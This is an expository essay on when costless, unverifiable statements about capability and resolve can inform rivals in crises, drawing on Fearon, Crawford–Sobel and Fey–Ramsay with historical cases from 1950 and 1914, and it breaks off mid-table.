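# When cheap talk about capability and resolve can be informative

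## Cheap talk, capability and resolve defined

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody, and makes claims the listener cannot check on receiving them. Economists have modelled it since the early 1980s, at first for advisers who know more than the people they advise, and political scientists later applied it to warnings and threats between states. In a dispute, each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and each would usually gain if the other overrated them. A listener who understands this has good reason to disregard what a rival says. Cheap talk between rivals can still sometimes change a rational listener's beliefs, and game theory can specify fairly precisely when.

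### The warning of October 1950

By the start of October 1950, American-led United Nations forces in the Korean War had beaten back the North Korean army and stood just south of the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China cannot sit and watch. He uses the phrase *yao guan*, meaning that China will "take charge" of the matter, or "take care" of it. According to the columnist Wang Xiangwei, Zhou had discussed the right English for the phrase with the interpreter beforehand. The version that Webb (1950) passed on to American embassies on 5 October, in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, was more exact. In this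 version, China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

American officials disagreed about whether the warning was a bluff, which here and below means a threat to fight by a side that would back down if challenged. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko 2007) examines their cables and memos. The ambassador in Moscow called the warning a "ploy". One State Department official thought it was probably a bluff, though perhaps not entirely, and suggested sending only South Korean troops north. The department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that it "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Those who doubted the warning prevailed, and American troops went north. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men over the Yalu River. Within four days Chinese divisions were crossing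 it, part of a force that Ovodenko puts at over 300,000.

### What a side knows about itself

Game theorists call what a player privately knows about itself its *type*. Two parts of a type matter most in a crisis. *Capability* is a side's ability to win a fight or do damage in one. *Resolve* is its willingness to fight over the issue, given how much it values the issue and what it would lose by fighting. MacArthur's estimate was wrong about China's capability, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson misjudged its resolve, thinking that a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness".

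The standard model of the problem comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose sides A and B dispute something worth *v* to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fight costs them *c*_A and *c*_B respectively. A's expected payoff from war is then *pv* − *c*_A, and B's is (1 − *p*)*v* − *c*_B. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players who can either agree on a split of $100 or fight over it, with even odds of winning and a cost of $20 each. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player. Neither will settle for less than that, but any split that gives A between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than a fight.

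In general, both sides prefer a settlement to war when A's share is worth between *pv* − *c*_A and *pv* + *c*_B. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so such a settlement exists whenever fighting costs either side anything. This result assumes that the sides can divide the thing in dispute, that neither is risk-seeking, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently.

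Capability affects *p*, A's chance of winning. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90. Resolve depends on the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize. If A's cost falls from $20 to $5, A will accept no less than $45, while B's limit stays the same. Caring more about the stakes has a similar effect. If A values the whole prize at $200 instead of $100 and its cost stays at $20, it will refuse any share below 40%, up from 30%.

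Since a peaceful bargain is always available, we still need to explain why anyone fights. Fearon's explanation starts from private information. Suppose A moves first and takes some part of the $100, after which B either acquiesces or goes to war. If A knows B's type, it takes the most B will accept without fighting, and there is no war. Now suppose, for illustration, that A doesn't know which of two types B is. An irresolute B has a war cost of $20 and will let A take up to $70. A resolute B has a war cost of $5 and will fight if A takes more than $55. A can safely take $55, or it can take $70 and end up in a war worth $30 to it if B is resolute. If *q* is the probability that B is resolute, taking $70 is worth 70(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 70 − 40*q*, on average, which is more than $55 whenever *q* is below 0.375. If A puts *q* at 0.2, it will therefore take $70 and accept a one-in-five chance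 of war. That war would leave A with $30 instead of the safe $55, and B no better off, since a resolute B gets $45 either way.

It looks as if a resolute B could prevent this by simply announcing what it is.

### What makes talk cheap

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the term as announcements that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "Costless" means only that the words don't directly affect anyone's payoff. They can still matter a great deal, because the listener may act on them and the speaker cares what the listener does.

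Take away any one of the three properties and the message becomes something else:

- **A costly signal** has a price that makes it unattractive to weaker or less resolved types. Mobilising troops is Fearon's stock example, because it raises the risk of war and a side that dreads war will hesitate to do it. The price has to bite harder on some types than on others. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, keeps such signals apart from "money burning", whose cost is the same for every type.
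- **A binding commitment** removes the speaker's freedom to do otherwise later. A side that mines the only bridge, with charges that go off under whoever crosses, no longer has to decide whether to carry out its threat.
- **Verifiable disclosure** lets the listener check the claim. A government might invite inspectors whom its rival trusts to count its divisions.

Zhou's warning comes close to cheap talk. He sent it privately through a third party, and China gave up nothing by sending it and remained free to stay out. But real cases are rarely pure cheap talk, and this warning came alongside troop concentrations in Manchuria that American intelligence was following. So when an official in Washington grew more worried in early October, it is hard to tell how much of the worry was due to Zhou's words and how much to the troops.

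### What one is and what one will do

"Our army is stronger than you think" is a statement about type, while "We will fight if you cross the parallel" is about intention. Both are cheap talk, but a careful listener has to ask different questions about each.

A claim about type is already true or false when the speaker makes it. Farrell and Rabin suggest that the listener ask whether the speaker would want the claim believed if it were true, and whether the speaker would also want it believed if it were false. They call a message *self-signaling* when the speaker wants it believed if and only if it is true.

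A claim about intention becomes true or false only later, and the listener's response can affect which. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-committing* if the speaker would have reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. In their example, two friends want to eat together, and one says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." This is self-committing because a friend who believes it will go there, and the speaker will then want to go there too. A promise to put high effort into a joint project is not self-committing if each partner does better by slacking.

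Threats fit this scheme less neatly than dinner plans. If the listener believes a threat and gives way, the speaker never has to carry it out, so the test applies only when the threat has failed. The listener has to ask whether the speaker would still want to fight once the line has been crossed. The answer depends largely on the speaker's type (*p*, *v* and *c*), but the speaker may not have made up its mind. China's leaders, for example, were still deciding whether to intervene when Zhou spoke to Panikkar. Statements of intention do have one advantage for the listener, because events can later expose a false one and the speaker's reputation can suffer for it.

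### Informative and influential messages

A message is *informative* if a rational listener holds different beliefs after hearing it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Go back to A, which starts out thinking that B is resolute with probability 0.2, and suppose that a resolute B always warns that it will fight over anything above $55. What A should conclude from the warning depends on how often an irresolute B would issue it too:

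| How often an irresolute B warns | A's belief that B is resolute, after a warning | What A takes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20 | $70 |
| Half the time | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33 | $70 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.50 | $55 |

If irresolute types always warn, A learns nothing. If they warn half the time, a warning raises A's belief from 0.2 to about 0.33, which is still below the 0.375 at which A would change course, so A takes the $70 anyway. If they warn only a quarter of the time, the warning changes what A does. An informative message that also changes the listener's action is *influential*. But once the warning works, as in the bottom row, an irresolute B would want to send it every time, which is Fearon's point about incentives to misrepresent.

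The American reaction in 1950 looks more like the middle row than the top one. Ovodenko finds that Zhou's warnings, together with other intelligence, made even doubtful officials more worried but were not enough to change the policy, whereas many accounts describe Washington as having ignored him. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent MacArthur instructions on what to do if the Chinese came in, and Zhou's statements were part of Truman's reason for calling the meeting of 15 October, but the advance went on. A cable from Hong Kong about a renewed Chinese warning shows a similar pattern on a small scale. Wilkinson (1950), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, reported a flurry in the "hypersensitive gold market" but no apparent change in the general opinion there that China was unlikely to fight.

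### Why ignoring each other is always an equilibrium

The table is based on an assumption about how often an irresolute B would warn. To find which frequencies B would have no incentive to change, game theorists look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every player does as well as it can, given its beliefs and the others' strategies, and beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after a message that no type sends under those strategies, so the listener may then believe anything that is possible in the model.

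Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and listeners ignore them. Suppose B says the same thing whatever its type. A then learns nothing, keeps its belief at 0.2 and takes $70. If B says something unexpected, A can still keep its belief at 0.2 and take $70, so B gains nothing by saying something else. These steps work whatever the payoffs are, and a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare checks them for an adviser and a decision-maker.

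Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. Sally wants the same. In one equilibrium, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In another, called a babbling equilibrium, the firm treats "my ability is high" as noise and gives her the easy job regardless. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd here, because people who share a language start from what words usually mean and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. In other games, the only equilibria are babbling ones. Graduate slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give two examples: games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and games in which the sender wants the same response whatever the truth.

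A crisis between rivals resembles the cases where cheap talk cannot be informative, because B wants A to take less whether or not B is resolute. It also differs from them, because war harms both sides and both want to avoid it. A babbling equilibrium certainly exists, but whether an informative one also exists is an open question.

AI agents that negotiate or compete for different principals (the people or organisations they act for, who can be held accountable for them) face the same problem. A buyer's agent may tell a seller's agent that its client will walk away from any price above $400. This message takes almost no effort to produce and doesn't commit the client to anything, and the seller's agent cannot see the client's instructions. A client willing to pay $500 has good reason to want the same message sent.

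## How much a costless message can say

In July 1914, German leaders needed to know whether Russia and Britain would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon asks why they didn't just ask the two countries, since an honest answer might have prevented the war. He argues that Russia had reason to give the same answer whether or not it was willing to fight.

### Why a claim of strength changes nothing

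Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every type of speaker wants the same response. Whether B is resolute or not, it would rather have a larger share than a smaller one.
2. Messages are free, so an irresolute B can say whatever a resolute B can say.
3. The two sides meet once, so there is no later crisis in which a lie could count against B.
4. Only one thing is at issue, so the only response B can angle for is more of it.

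Suppose one announcement got B a larger offer than another. Every type of B that would gain from the larger offer would make that announcement. A would then have no reason to treat it as a sign of resolve or to offer more in response.

For example, suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, and each would win a war over it with probability 1/2. War costs A 20. It costs B 10 if B is resolute and 40 if B is irresolute. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to A, 50 − 10 = 40 to a resolute B and 50 − 40 = 10 to an irresolute B. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as war. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is resolute.

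Only offers of 10 and 40 are worth considering. Anything between them satisfies the same type as 10 does but concedes more, and anything below 10 makes war certain.

| A offers | Irresolute B (probability 0.7) | Resolute B (probability 0.3) | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accepts; A keeps 60 | Accepts; A keeps 60 | 60 |
| 10 | Accepts; A keeps 90 | Fights; A gets 30 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 |

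A offers 10 and accepts a 30% risk of war. It would raise its offer to 40 only if it thought B was at least as likely to be resolute as irresolute.

Can B say anything to raise the offer? Take whichever announcement gives B the best chance of being offered 40. An irresolute B will certainly make it, because 40 is better than 10. A resolute B may or may not, since it ends up with 40 either way, by accepting or by fighting. So among the Bs who make this announcement, the resolute share is at most 0.3, which is well short of the 0.5 that A would need. A answers with 10, and the "best" announcement turns out to be worth nothing. (If several announcements are equally good, the resolute share must be 0.3 or less for at least one of them, and the same thing happens.)

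Fearon proves a more general version, in which B's cost of war can take many values. He first shows that two announcements cannot lead to different demands, because any B that would have accepted the larger demand would switch to the announcement that brings the smaller one. He then shows that if A makes the same demand whatever it hears, that must be the demand A would have made on its original beliefs. The proof covers only equilibria in which A does not randomise its demand. Fearon suspected that randomising would make no difference but could not show it. It makes none in the two-type example, because the argument above was about the *chance* of getting 40.

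If A knew B's type, it would offer 40 to a resolute B and 10 to an irresolute one, for an average payoff of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 90 = 81, which is 9 more than it gets without knowing. B loses nothing when A doesn't know, because each type gets exactly its war payoff either way, so even an honest, resolute B has nothing to gain from being believed. This result is partly an artefact of letting A make the only offer, which gives A all the gains from avoiding war.

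A bare claim can inform A without changing what A does. If a resolute B always warns and an irresolute B does so half the time, a warning raises A's belief that B is resolute from 0.3 to about 0.46. That is still under 0.5, so A offers 10 whatever it hears. Neither type of B then has a reason to change what it says, so this is an equilibrium. The risk of war is about 46% after a warning and zero after silence. Since B warns 65% of the time, the overall risk is still 30%. Fearon allows for this in a remark at the end of his appendix. On his premises, talk cannot change A's demand or the overall risk of war.

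The German record from 1914 partly supports the argument. On 18 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Jagow had discounted the warning before it came, as would any listener who knew that Russia would bluster whatever it meant to do. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because one school of historians holds that German leaders wanted the war. If they did, even a Russian warning that they fully believed might not have stopped them.

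### The same problem with promises of peace

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) reaches the same result for speakers who want to look harmless rather than strong. It studies a *security dilemma*, in which each side would rather live in peace but will attack if it thinks the other is likely enough to attack. If both sides hold back, each gets 1. If both attack, each gets 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the other side loses ℓ. A side may also be "bad", in which case it always attacks. Before the two sides act, one of them can send the other a free private message, either dovish or hawkish.

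Normal and bad speakers both want the listener to hold back, the normal speaker because that makes peace possible and the bad speaker because an unprepared victim is worth *g* to it. Both therefore prefer whichever message makes restraint more likely, so the message cannot separate them. The paper's Proposition 6 is that every equilibrium of this game in which strategies do not change over time is babbling.

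Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then propose a repair, which is to give the dovish message a very small cost. The cost is lowest for a normal speaker whose past experience of the other side was reassuring, higher for a normal speaker whose experience was alarming, and at least that high for a bad speaker. In their Proposition 7, only the reassured speakers send the dovish message, and a normal listener who hears it holds back with probability *c* / [(1 − μ)*g*], where *c* is the alarmed speaker's cost and μ is that speaker's estimate of the probability that the listener is bad. The cost difference can be arbitrarily small.

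The formula implies only a small effect. If *g* and μ are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, the listener holds back 4% of the time, and this falls to zero along with the cost. There also seems to be a gap in the proof. With only a 4% chance that the listener will hold back, the speaker's best move after sending the dovish message is to attack, and the proof has it do so. But according to the paper's Lemma 1, a listener who foresees the attack should not hold back at all. If ℓ is 1, holding back makes sense for each side only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the other will hold back. For the dovish message to achieve that within the same construction, the alarmed speaker's cost would have to be about 0.17, a sixth of the value of peace, which is no longer tiny. This doesn't affect the impossibility result. The repair correctly illustrates that costs which fall harder on the less peaceable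 types can make a message informative, but it doesn't show that a negligible cost is enough.

### A speaker who wants only a little more

A speaker like B, who always wants more, changes nothing by talking. Sally can simply tell the truth because she wants the same job assignment as the firm does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the case in between, where the speaker wants somewhat more than the truth would bring, but not as much as possible. Such a speaker's talk can be more informative than B's.

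In the standard version of their model, a sender knows a number θ, the *state*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a free message, and a receiver who doesn't know θ chooses an action *a*. Their losses are:

- receiver: (*a* − θ)²
- sender: (*a* − θ − *b*)²

The receiver wants the action to match the state, and the sender wants it to exceed the state by *b*, the bias. The sender might be a general who knows what share of the army's reserves the front needs, and the receiver a minister who decides how much to send. With a bias of 0.05, a general who needs 30% of the reserves wants 35%.

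Exactly honest requests cannot last here, because the sender can always gain by slightly overstating a precise number. If the minister sent whatever the general asked for, a general who needed 0.30 would ask for 0.35. If the minister learned to subtract 0.05 from each request, the general would add more.

It is harder to exaggerate slightly when a statement is vague. Suppose the general says only which of several intervals the state θ lies in, with cut-points *t*₀ = 0 < *t*₁ < … < *t*_N = 1. The minister's best choice is then the midpoint of the reported interval. The general could name the next interval up, but this would raise the action to that interval's midpoint, which may be a larger increase than the general wants.

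For this to be an equilibrium, a general whose state is exactly at a cut-point *t*_j must be indifferent between naming the interval below it and the one above. Otherwise generals just to one side of the cut-point would want to cross it. Indifference means that the general's ideal action, *t*_j + *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

*t*_j + *b* = ½ [ (*t*_{j−1} + *t*_j)/2 + (*t*_j + *t*_{j+1})/2 ]

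Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*t*_{j+1} − *t*_j = (*t*_j − *t*_{j−1}) + 4*b*

So each interval is longer than the one before it by 4*b*. If the first has length *L*, the lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on. With *N* intervals they add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this must equal 1. Hence

*L* = [1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)] / *N*

The first interval must have positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this condition is the greatest number of intervals that one costless message can distinguish.

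With *b* = 0.05, three intervals satisfy the condition (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) and four do not (1.2). The intervals have lengths of 0.4/3 (about 0.133), 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-points are at about 0.133 and 0.467. In effect, the general can say "a little", "some" or "a lot", and the minister sends 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 of the reserves. A general at the first cut-point would like 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.3.

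The intervals get wider towards the top because the general's bias is upwards. When the general admits to needing only a little, the minister learns the state to within 0.133, but "a lot" covers more than half of the possibilities.

How good is this for the minister? Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared error of choosing the midpoint is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. For *b* = 0.05 this is about 0.016. If the general babbled, the minister would always send half the reserves, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Three vague phrases remove about four-fifths of the error. Other biases give:

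| Bias | Most intervals | Cut-points | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.023 to 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

Communication stops once the bias *b* reaches 1/4, because two intervals require 4*b* to be less than 1. When *b* = 1/4, a general who needs nothing (the lowest state) would like to get 0.25, which is equally far from 0 and from the 0.5 that an uninformed minister would send. The general therefore gains nothing by revealing that nothing is needed, and if the bias is above 1/4, the general prefers the minister to stay ignorant.

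The general loses from vagueness too. The general's expected loss is the minister's expected squared error plus *b*², so at a bias of 0.05 it is about 0.018 with three intervals and 0.086 with babbling. If the general were bound to tell the exact truth, the loss would be 0.0025. Both would agree to full honesty before the general learns the state, but afterwards the general is tempted to misstate the number slightly, and the minister knows this.

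### How firm the limit is

Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium of their model takes this interval form, under more general assumptions than the ones used here. With a bias of 0.05, the model also has a two-interval equilibrium and a babbling equilibrium. The three-interval equilibrium is the most informative, and it is the best for both sides before the sender learns its private information. That is a reason to expect people to use it, but Crawford and Sobel do not prove that they will.

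Chen, Kartik and Sobel give a further reason, which the economist Alexander Wolitzky sets out in graduate slides for MIT OpenCourseWare. Since everyone knows that the sender wants to exaggerate, a confession that the state is 0 ought to be believable, and a plausible equilibrium should not leave the sender in that state wishing to confess. With a bias of 0.05, the general who needs nothing would ideally like 0.05, and a believed confession would bring 0. Under babbling the minister sends 0.5, and with two intervals the lowest message brings 0.2, so in both cases the general would rather confess. With three intervals the lowest message brings 0.067, which the general prefers to confessing. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports a related result by Kartik: only the most informative equilibria survive as the cost of misreporting shrinks to zero, provided that higher states go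 with higher messages. A negligible cost of lying can therefore help to choose among equilibria that already exist, even if it cannot create much information where none was possible.

The limit also depends on the state varying continuously. If θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the sender's smallest possible lie is off by 1/4, and full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1/8. With a bias of 3/16, as in Wolitzky's example, a sender in state 0 would do better by claiming 1/4. A speaker may find it easier to be honest about whether a country has one aircraft carrier or two than about how well its crews are trained, at least when the speaker's bias is small.

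The cut-off at 1/4 applies to a single message that arrives exactly as sent. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that a longer exchange can do better than a single message for biases from 1/8 up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. Blume and colleagues show that some random error in transmission can also help, for almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example of Roger Myerson's in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and releases it in just one of two states. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it at home or it got lost. Because of this doubt, keeping the pigeon at home doesn't reveal the other state, which makes honest communication possible where a reliable pigeon would have conveyed no information. These refinements move the limit, but they all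 still require the sender's interests to partly match the receiver's.

Real speakers may also reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight large language models the sender's role in this game and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows two intervals, or 0.18 on a scale where 1 means the message fully reveals the state. The models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. They mostly stated the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the state, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Some of the models could clearly have played the game as the theory describes. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, those that reason before answering named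 a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model. Crawford and Sobel's limit therefore applies to speakers who mislead whenever it benefits them, and other speakers can reveal much more.

### Whether a rival is a biased adviser

If a crisis were a Crawford–Sobel game with a fairly large bias, the state would be B's payoff from war, the action would be A's offer, and B would exaggerate somewhat. Rivals could then exchange at least rough truths, as long as their interests didn't differ too much.

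But the intervals are possible only because the sender can get more than it wants. A general who needs 0.10 of the reserves would ideally like 0.15, and so prefers the 0.067 that "a little" brings to the 0.3 that "some" brings. An irresolute B whose war payoff is 10 always prefers a larger offer, so it would rather have 40 than 10, and 90 than 40. No type of B is indifferent between a low offer that it would accept and a higher one, so no cut-point can exist. For the general to want all the reserves in every state, as B wants the largest offer, the bias would have to be at least 1, four times the level at which a message stops conveying anything.

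Wolitzky's slides treat speakers of this kind separately, as senders whose preferences don't depend on the state. Such senders can sometimes be informative, but only if they are indifferent among all the messages they send. When the dispute is about dividing a single good, this again means that their warnings change A's beliefs without changing its offer.

A doesn't fit the receiver's role very well either. The minister loses equally by sending slightly too much or slightly too little, whereas A, facing a resolute B, loses 1 by offering 41 instead of 40 but 30 by offering 39, because an offer of 39 leads to war.

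Even where the model fits, the bias may not be fixed. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026), an employee tells a manager how ambitious a project should be, and wants it more ambitious than the manager does. This bias grows with the employee's potential, which neither of them knows exactly. Suppose the bias is a tenth of the employee's expected potential, and that potential is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. Without an assessment, the expected potential is 1.75 and the bias is 0.175, which allows two intervals. If the firm publishes an assessment, the bias becomes 0.05 after a bad result, which allows three intervals, and 0.3 after a good one, which allows no informative message. Better public information about the speaker can thus make the speaker's own statements less informative. Something similar could happen between states if evidence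 of a country's strength also made it want more, although the paper does not discuss that case.

Crawford and Sobel show that a conflict of interest doesn't by itself make talk worthless, because a speaker with a known motive to exaggerate can still honestly convey coarse information. Their model doesn't show that this is possible in a crisis, because in Fearon's version of a crisis the speaker always wants a larger concession.

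### Where the premises can fail

For talk to change what A does in a crisis, at least one of the four premises behind Fearon's result has to be false.

The premise that only one thing is at issue is often false, because a state usually has several demands. It can say which of them it would fight for. Pressing one may require it to give up some of its claim to another, so it no longer gains by calling everything vital. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) builds on Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result that talk about several issues can be informative where talk about any one of them would not be.

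Different types may also want different responses. Sounding tough might lead A to arm, strike first or abandon talks that an irresolute B badly wants to continue. The message still has no direct effect on payoffs, but being believed carries risks that some types are more willing to accept than others. Fearon himself cites work by Farrell and Gibbons in which cheap talk credibly shows that a party is willing to negotiate seriously.

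The assumption that messages are costless does not hold when B sends a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, instead of using words alone. Fearon warns that such signals rarely remove the danger of miscalculation and may increase it, because the actions that best prove resolve tend to create a real risk of war.

Finally, the two sides may face each other again. Fearon concedes in a footnote that his conclusion changes if similar disputes are likely enough to recur for reputations to form. The political scientist Anne Sartori modeled this possibility. In her model, a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed in the next crisis. An irresolute B therefore has something to lose by claiming to be resolute, even though the claim is still costless to make.

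## Why claims about capability differ from claims about resolve

In the last section's example, B's secret was its cost of war. If its secret had instead been the quality of its army, the problem would have changed for A too.

If the prize is worth 100, each side is equally likely to win, and war costs A 20, then A's expected payoff from war is 30. Learning that war would cost B 10 rather than 40 doesn't change that payoff; it changes only the least B will accept instead of fighting. But if A learns that B would win with probability 0.7 rather than 0.5, war becomes worth 20 more to B, and A's own expected payoff falls from 30 to 10.

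Economists say that the sides have *private values* when one side's secret affects only its own payoff from war, and *interdependent values* when it also affects the other side's payoff. Secrets about resolve are the first kind, and secrets about strength are the second. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) gives a historical example of each. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but not of how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

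The distinction matters because bargaining itself reveals information. Suppose B asks for surprisingly little. If A was unsure about B's costs of fighting, A now suspects that B is reluctant to fight, so A may press for more, but it finds war no more attractive than before. If A was unsure about B's strength, A now suspects that it would win a war, and it may prefer war to terms it would have accepted before hearing B's demand.

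### What any bargaining procedure can guarantee

Most results about crisis bargaining depend on who makes offers and in what order. Fey and Ramsay wanted results that hold for any procedure, including direct haggling, arbitration and shuttle diplomacy. They used the *revelation principle*, by which any equilibrium of any procedure has the same outcome as some simpler procedure where each side just reports its type and has no reason to lie. So if no truthful reporting procedure can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

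The analysis assumes that a peaceful settlement divides the whole prize, that each side's secret is statistically independent of the other's, and that agreements are voluntary, meaning either side can always fight if it expects to do better that way. A procedure counts as peaceful only if it never leads to war, whatever the two sides' secrets are.

When only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can always avoid war by proposing that each side take a share equal to its known probability of winning. If the odds are even, each side gets half. Fighting would give each side the same share on average, minus the costs of war, so neither gains by refusing.

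But Fey and Ramsay prove that the arbitrator's proposal cannot depend on resolve. With no risk of war to deter them, all types would make whichever announcement brought the best terms, as in Fearon's argument. All types must therefore expect the same settlement, and if some types have costs close to zero, that settlement must equal the probability of winning. Resolute types can do better than irresolute ones only where there is some risk of war. The parties also might not choose the peaceful procedure. In the last section's example, A expected 72 from its risky offer of 10, so it would be unlikely to agree to an even split.

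When strength is private, there may be no peaceful procedure to choose. All types must again expect the same settlement, so each side has to get enough to satisfy the strongest type it might be. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the chances of winning that the strongest type of each side expects, averaged over the rivals it might face, and measure the costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the prize. The strongest types will accept no less than *s*₁ − *c*₁ and *s*₂ − *c*₂. These fit within a single prize only if

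*c*₁ + *c*₂ ≥ *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1

If the combined costs are lower than this, every procedure leads to war between some types.

Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.4, a strong side beats a weak one 75% of the time, and equals have even odds. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength then expects to win with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. If both sides are strong, the chances they give themselves add up to 1.3, even though only one can win. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, each strong side insists on at least 55, so their demands total 110. An outside power could make a settlement possible by adding 10 to the prize. This problem can't arise when only costs are private, because both sides work from the same odds and their chances of winning add up to 1.

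Uncertainty on one side can be enough to make war possible. In a model by the political scientist William Reed, one side knows the true odds of winning and the other knows only that they lie between *a* and *b*, with every value equally likely. Guaranteed peace then requires the two sides' combined costs of war to be at least (*b* − *a*)/2 of the prize. If the odds could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the minimum is 20% of the prize. With the take-it-or-leave-it offer that Reed actually studied, the minimum is 40%.

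A guarantee is a demanding standard, though. A procedure that led to war once in a thousand crises would fail it, just as one that always led to war would. Finding out whether talk can at least make war less likely requires looking at particular procedures, as Hörner and his co-authors do in the work discussed below.

### Showing strength and hiding it

A government that wants to be believed can often show its capability directly, for example by testing a missile in front of foreign observers. It has no comparable way to show its resolve, because resolve concerns what its leaders would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. Outsiders can only infer it from what those leaders have risked or done before.

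A display can itself be fake. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, mention Soviet parades in which jets carried dummy missiles, and the cardboard tanks that Serbians put in their towns during NATO's air strikes.

Evidence good enough to convince a rival of a capability may also help the rival prepare for it. Suppose war destroys 20 of a prize worth 100, and one side has a 75% chance of winning because of a weapon its rival has never seen. War is then worth 0.75 × 80 = 60 to that side. If it demonstrates the weapon and the rival adapts, its chance of winning might fall to 60%. War would then be worth only 48, so the side would do better to accept half the prize.

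A side whose plans depend on surprise may prefer to be underrated. It will get worse offers, but it will have better odds in a war if bargaining fails. The Arab plan of 1973 relied on surprise, so Egypt and Syria could not have advertised their readiness without spoiling it. China faced a similar choice in 1950. Revealing the size of its force might have made Zhou's warning more believable in Washington, but it would also have helped MacArthur prepare. Silence about strength is therefore not good evidence of weakness. Revealing resolve is less risky in this respect, because a rival who learns that a side is willing to fight may arm, but doesn't learn how to beat it.

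### Peace talks between sides of unknown strength

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, ask how much unverifiable talk can achieve when strength is the secret. Each of two sides is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise. War shrinks the prize from 1 to θ. A strong side fighting a weak one expects a share *p* of what remains, and equals expect half each. Two ratios determine the results:

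- λ = *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds that a side is strong
- γ = (*p*θ − ½)/(½ − θ/2), which compares what a strong side gains by fighting a weak rival, instead of splitting the prize evenly, with what it loses by fighting a strong one

If λ is at least γ, strong rivals are so common that everyone accepts an even split. The interesting cases are when λ is below γ.

For an illustration, keep *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.4, and let war destroy a fifth of the prize, so that θ = 0.8. Then γ is 1 and λ is 2/3. Out of a prize of 100, war is worth:

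| | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| To a strong side | 40 | 60 |
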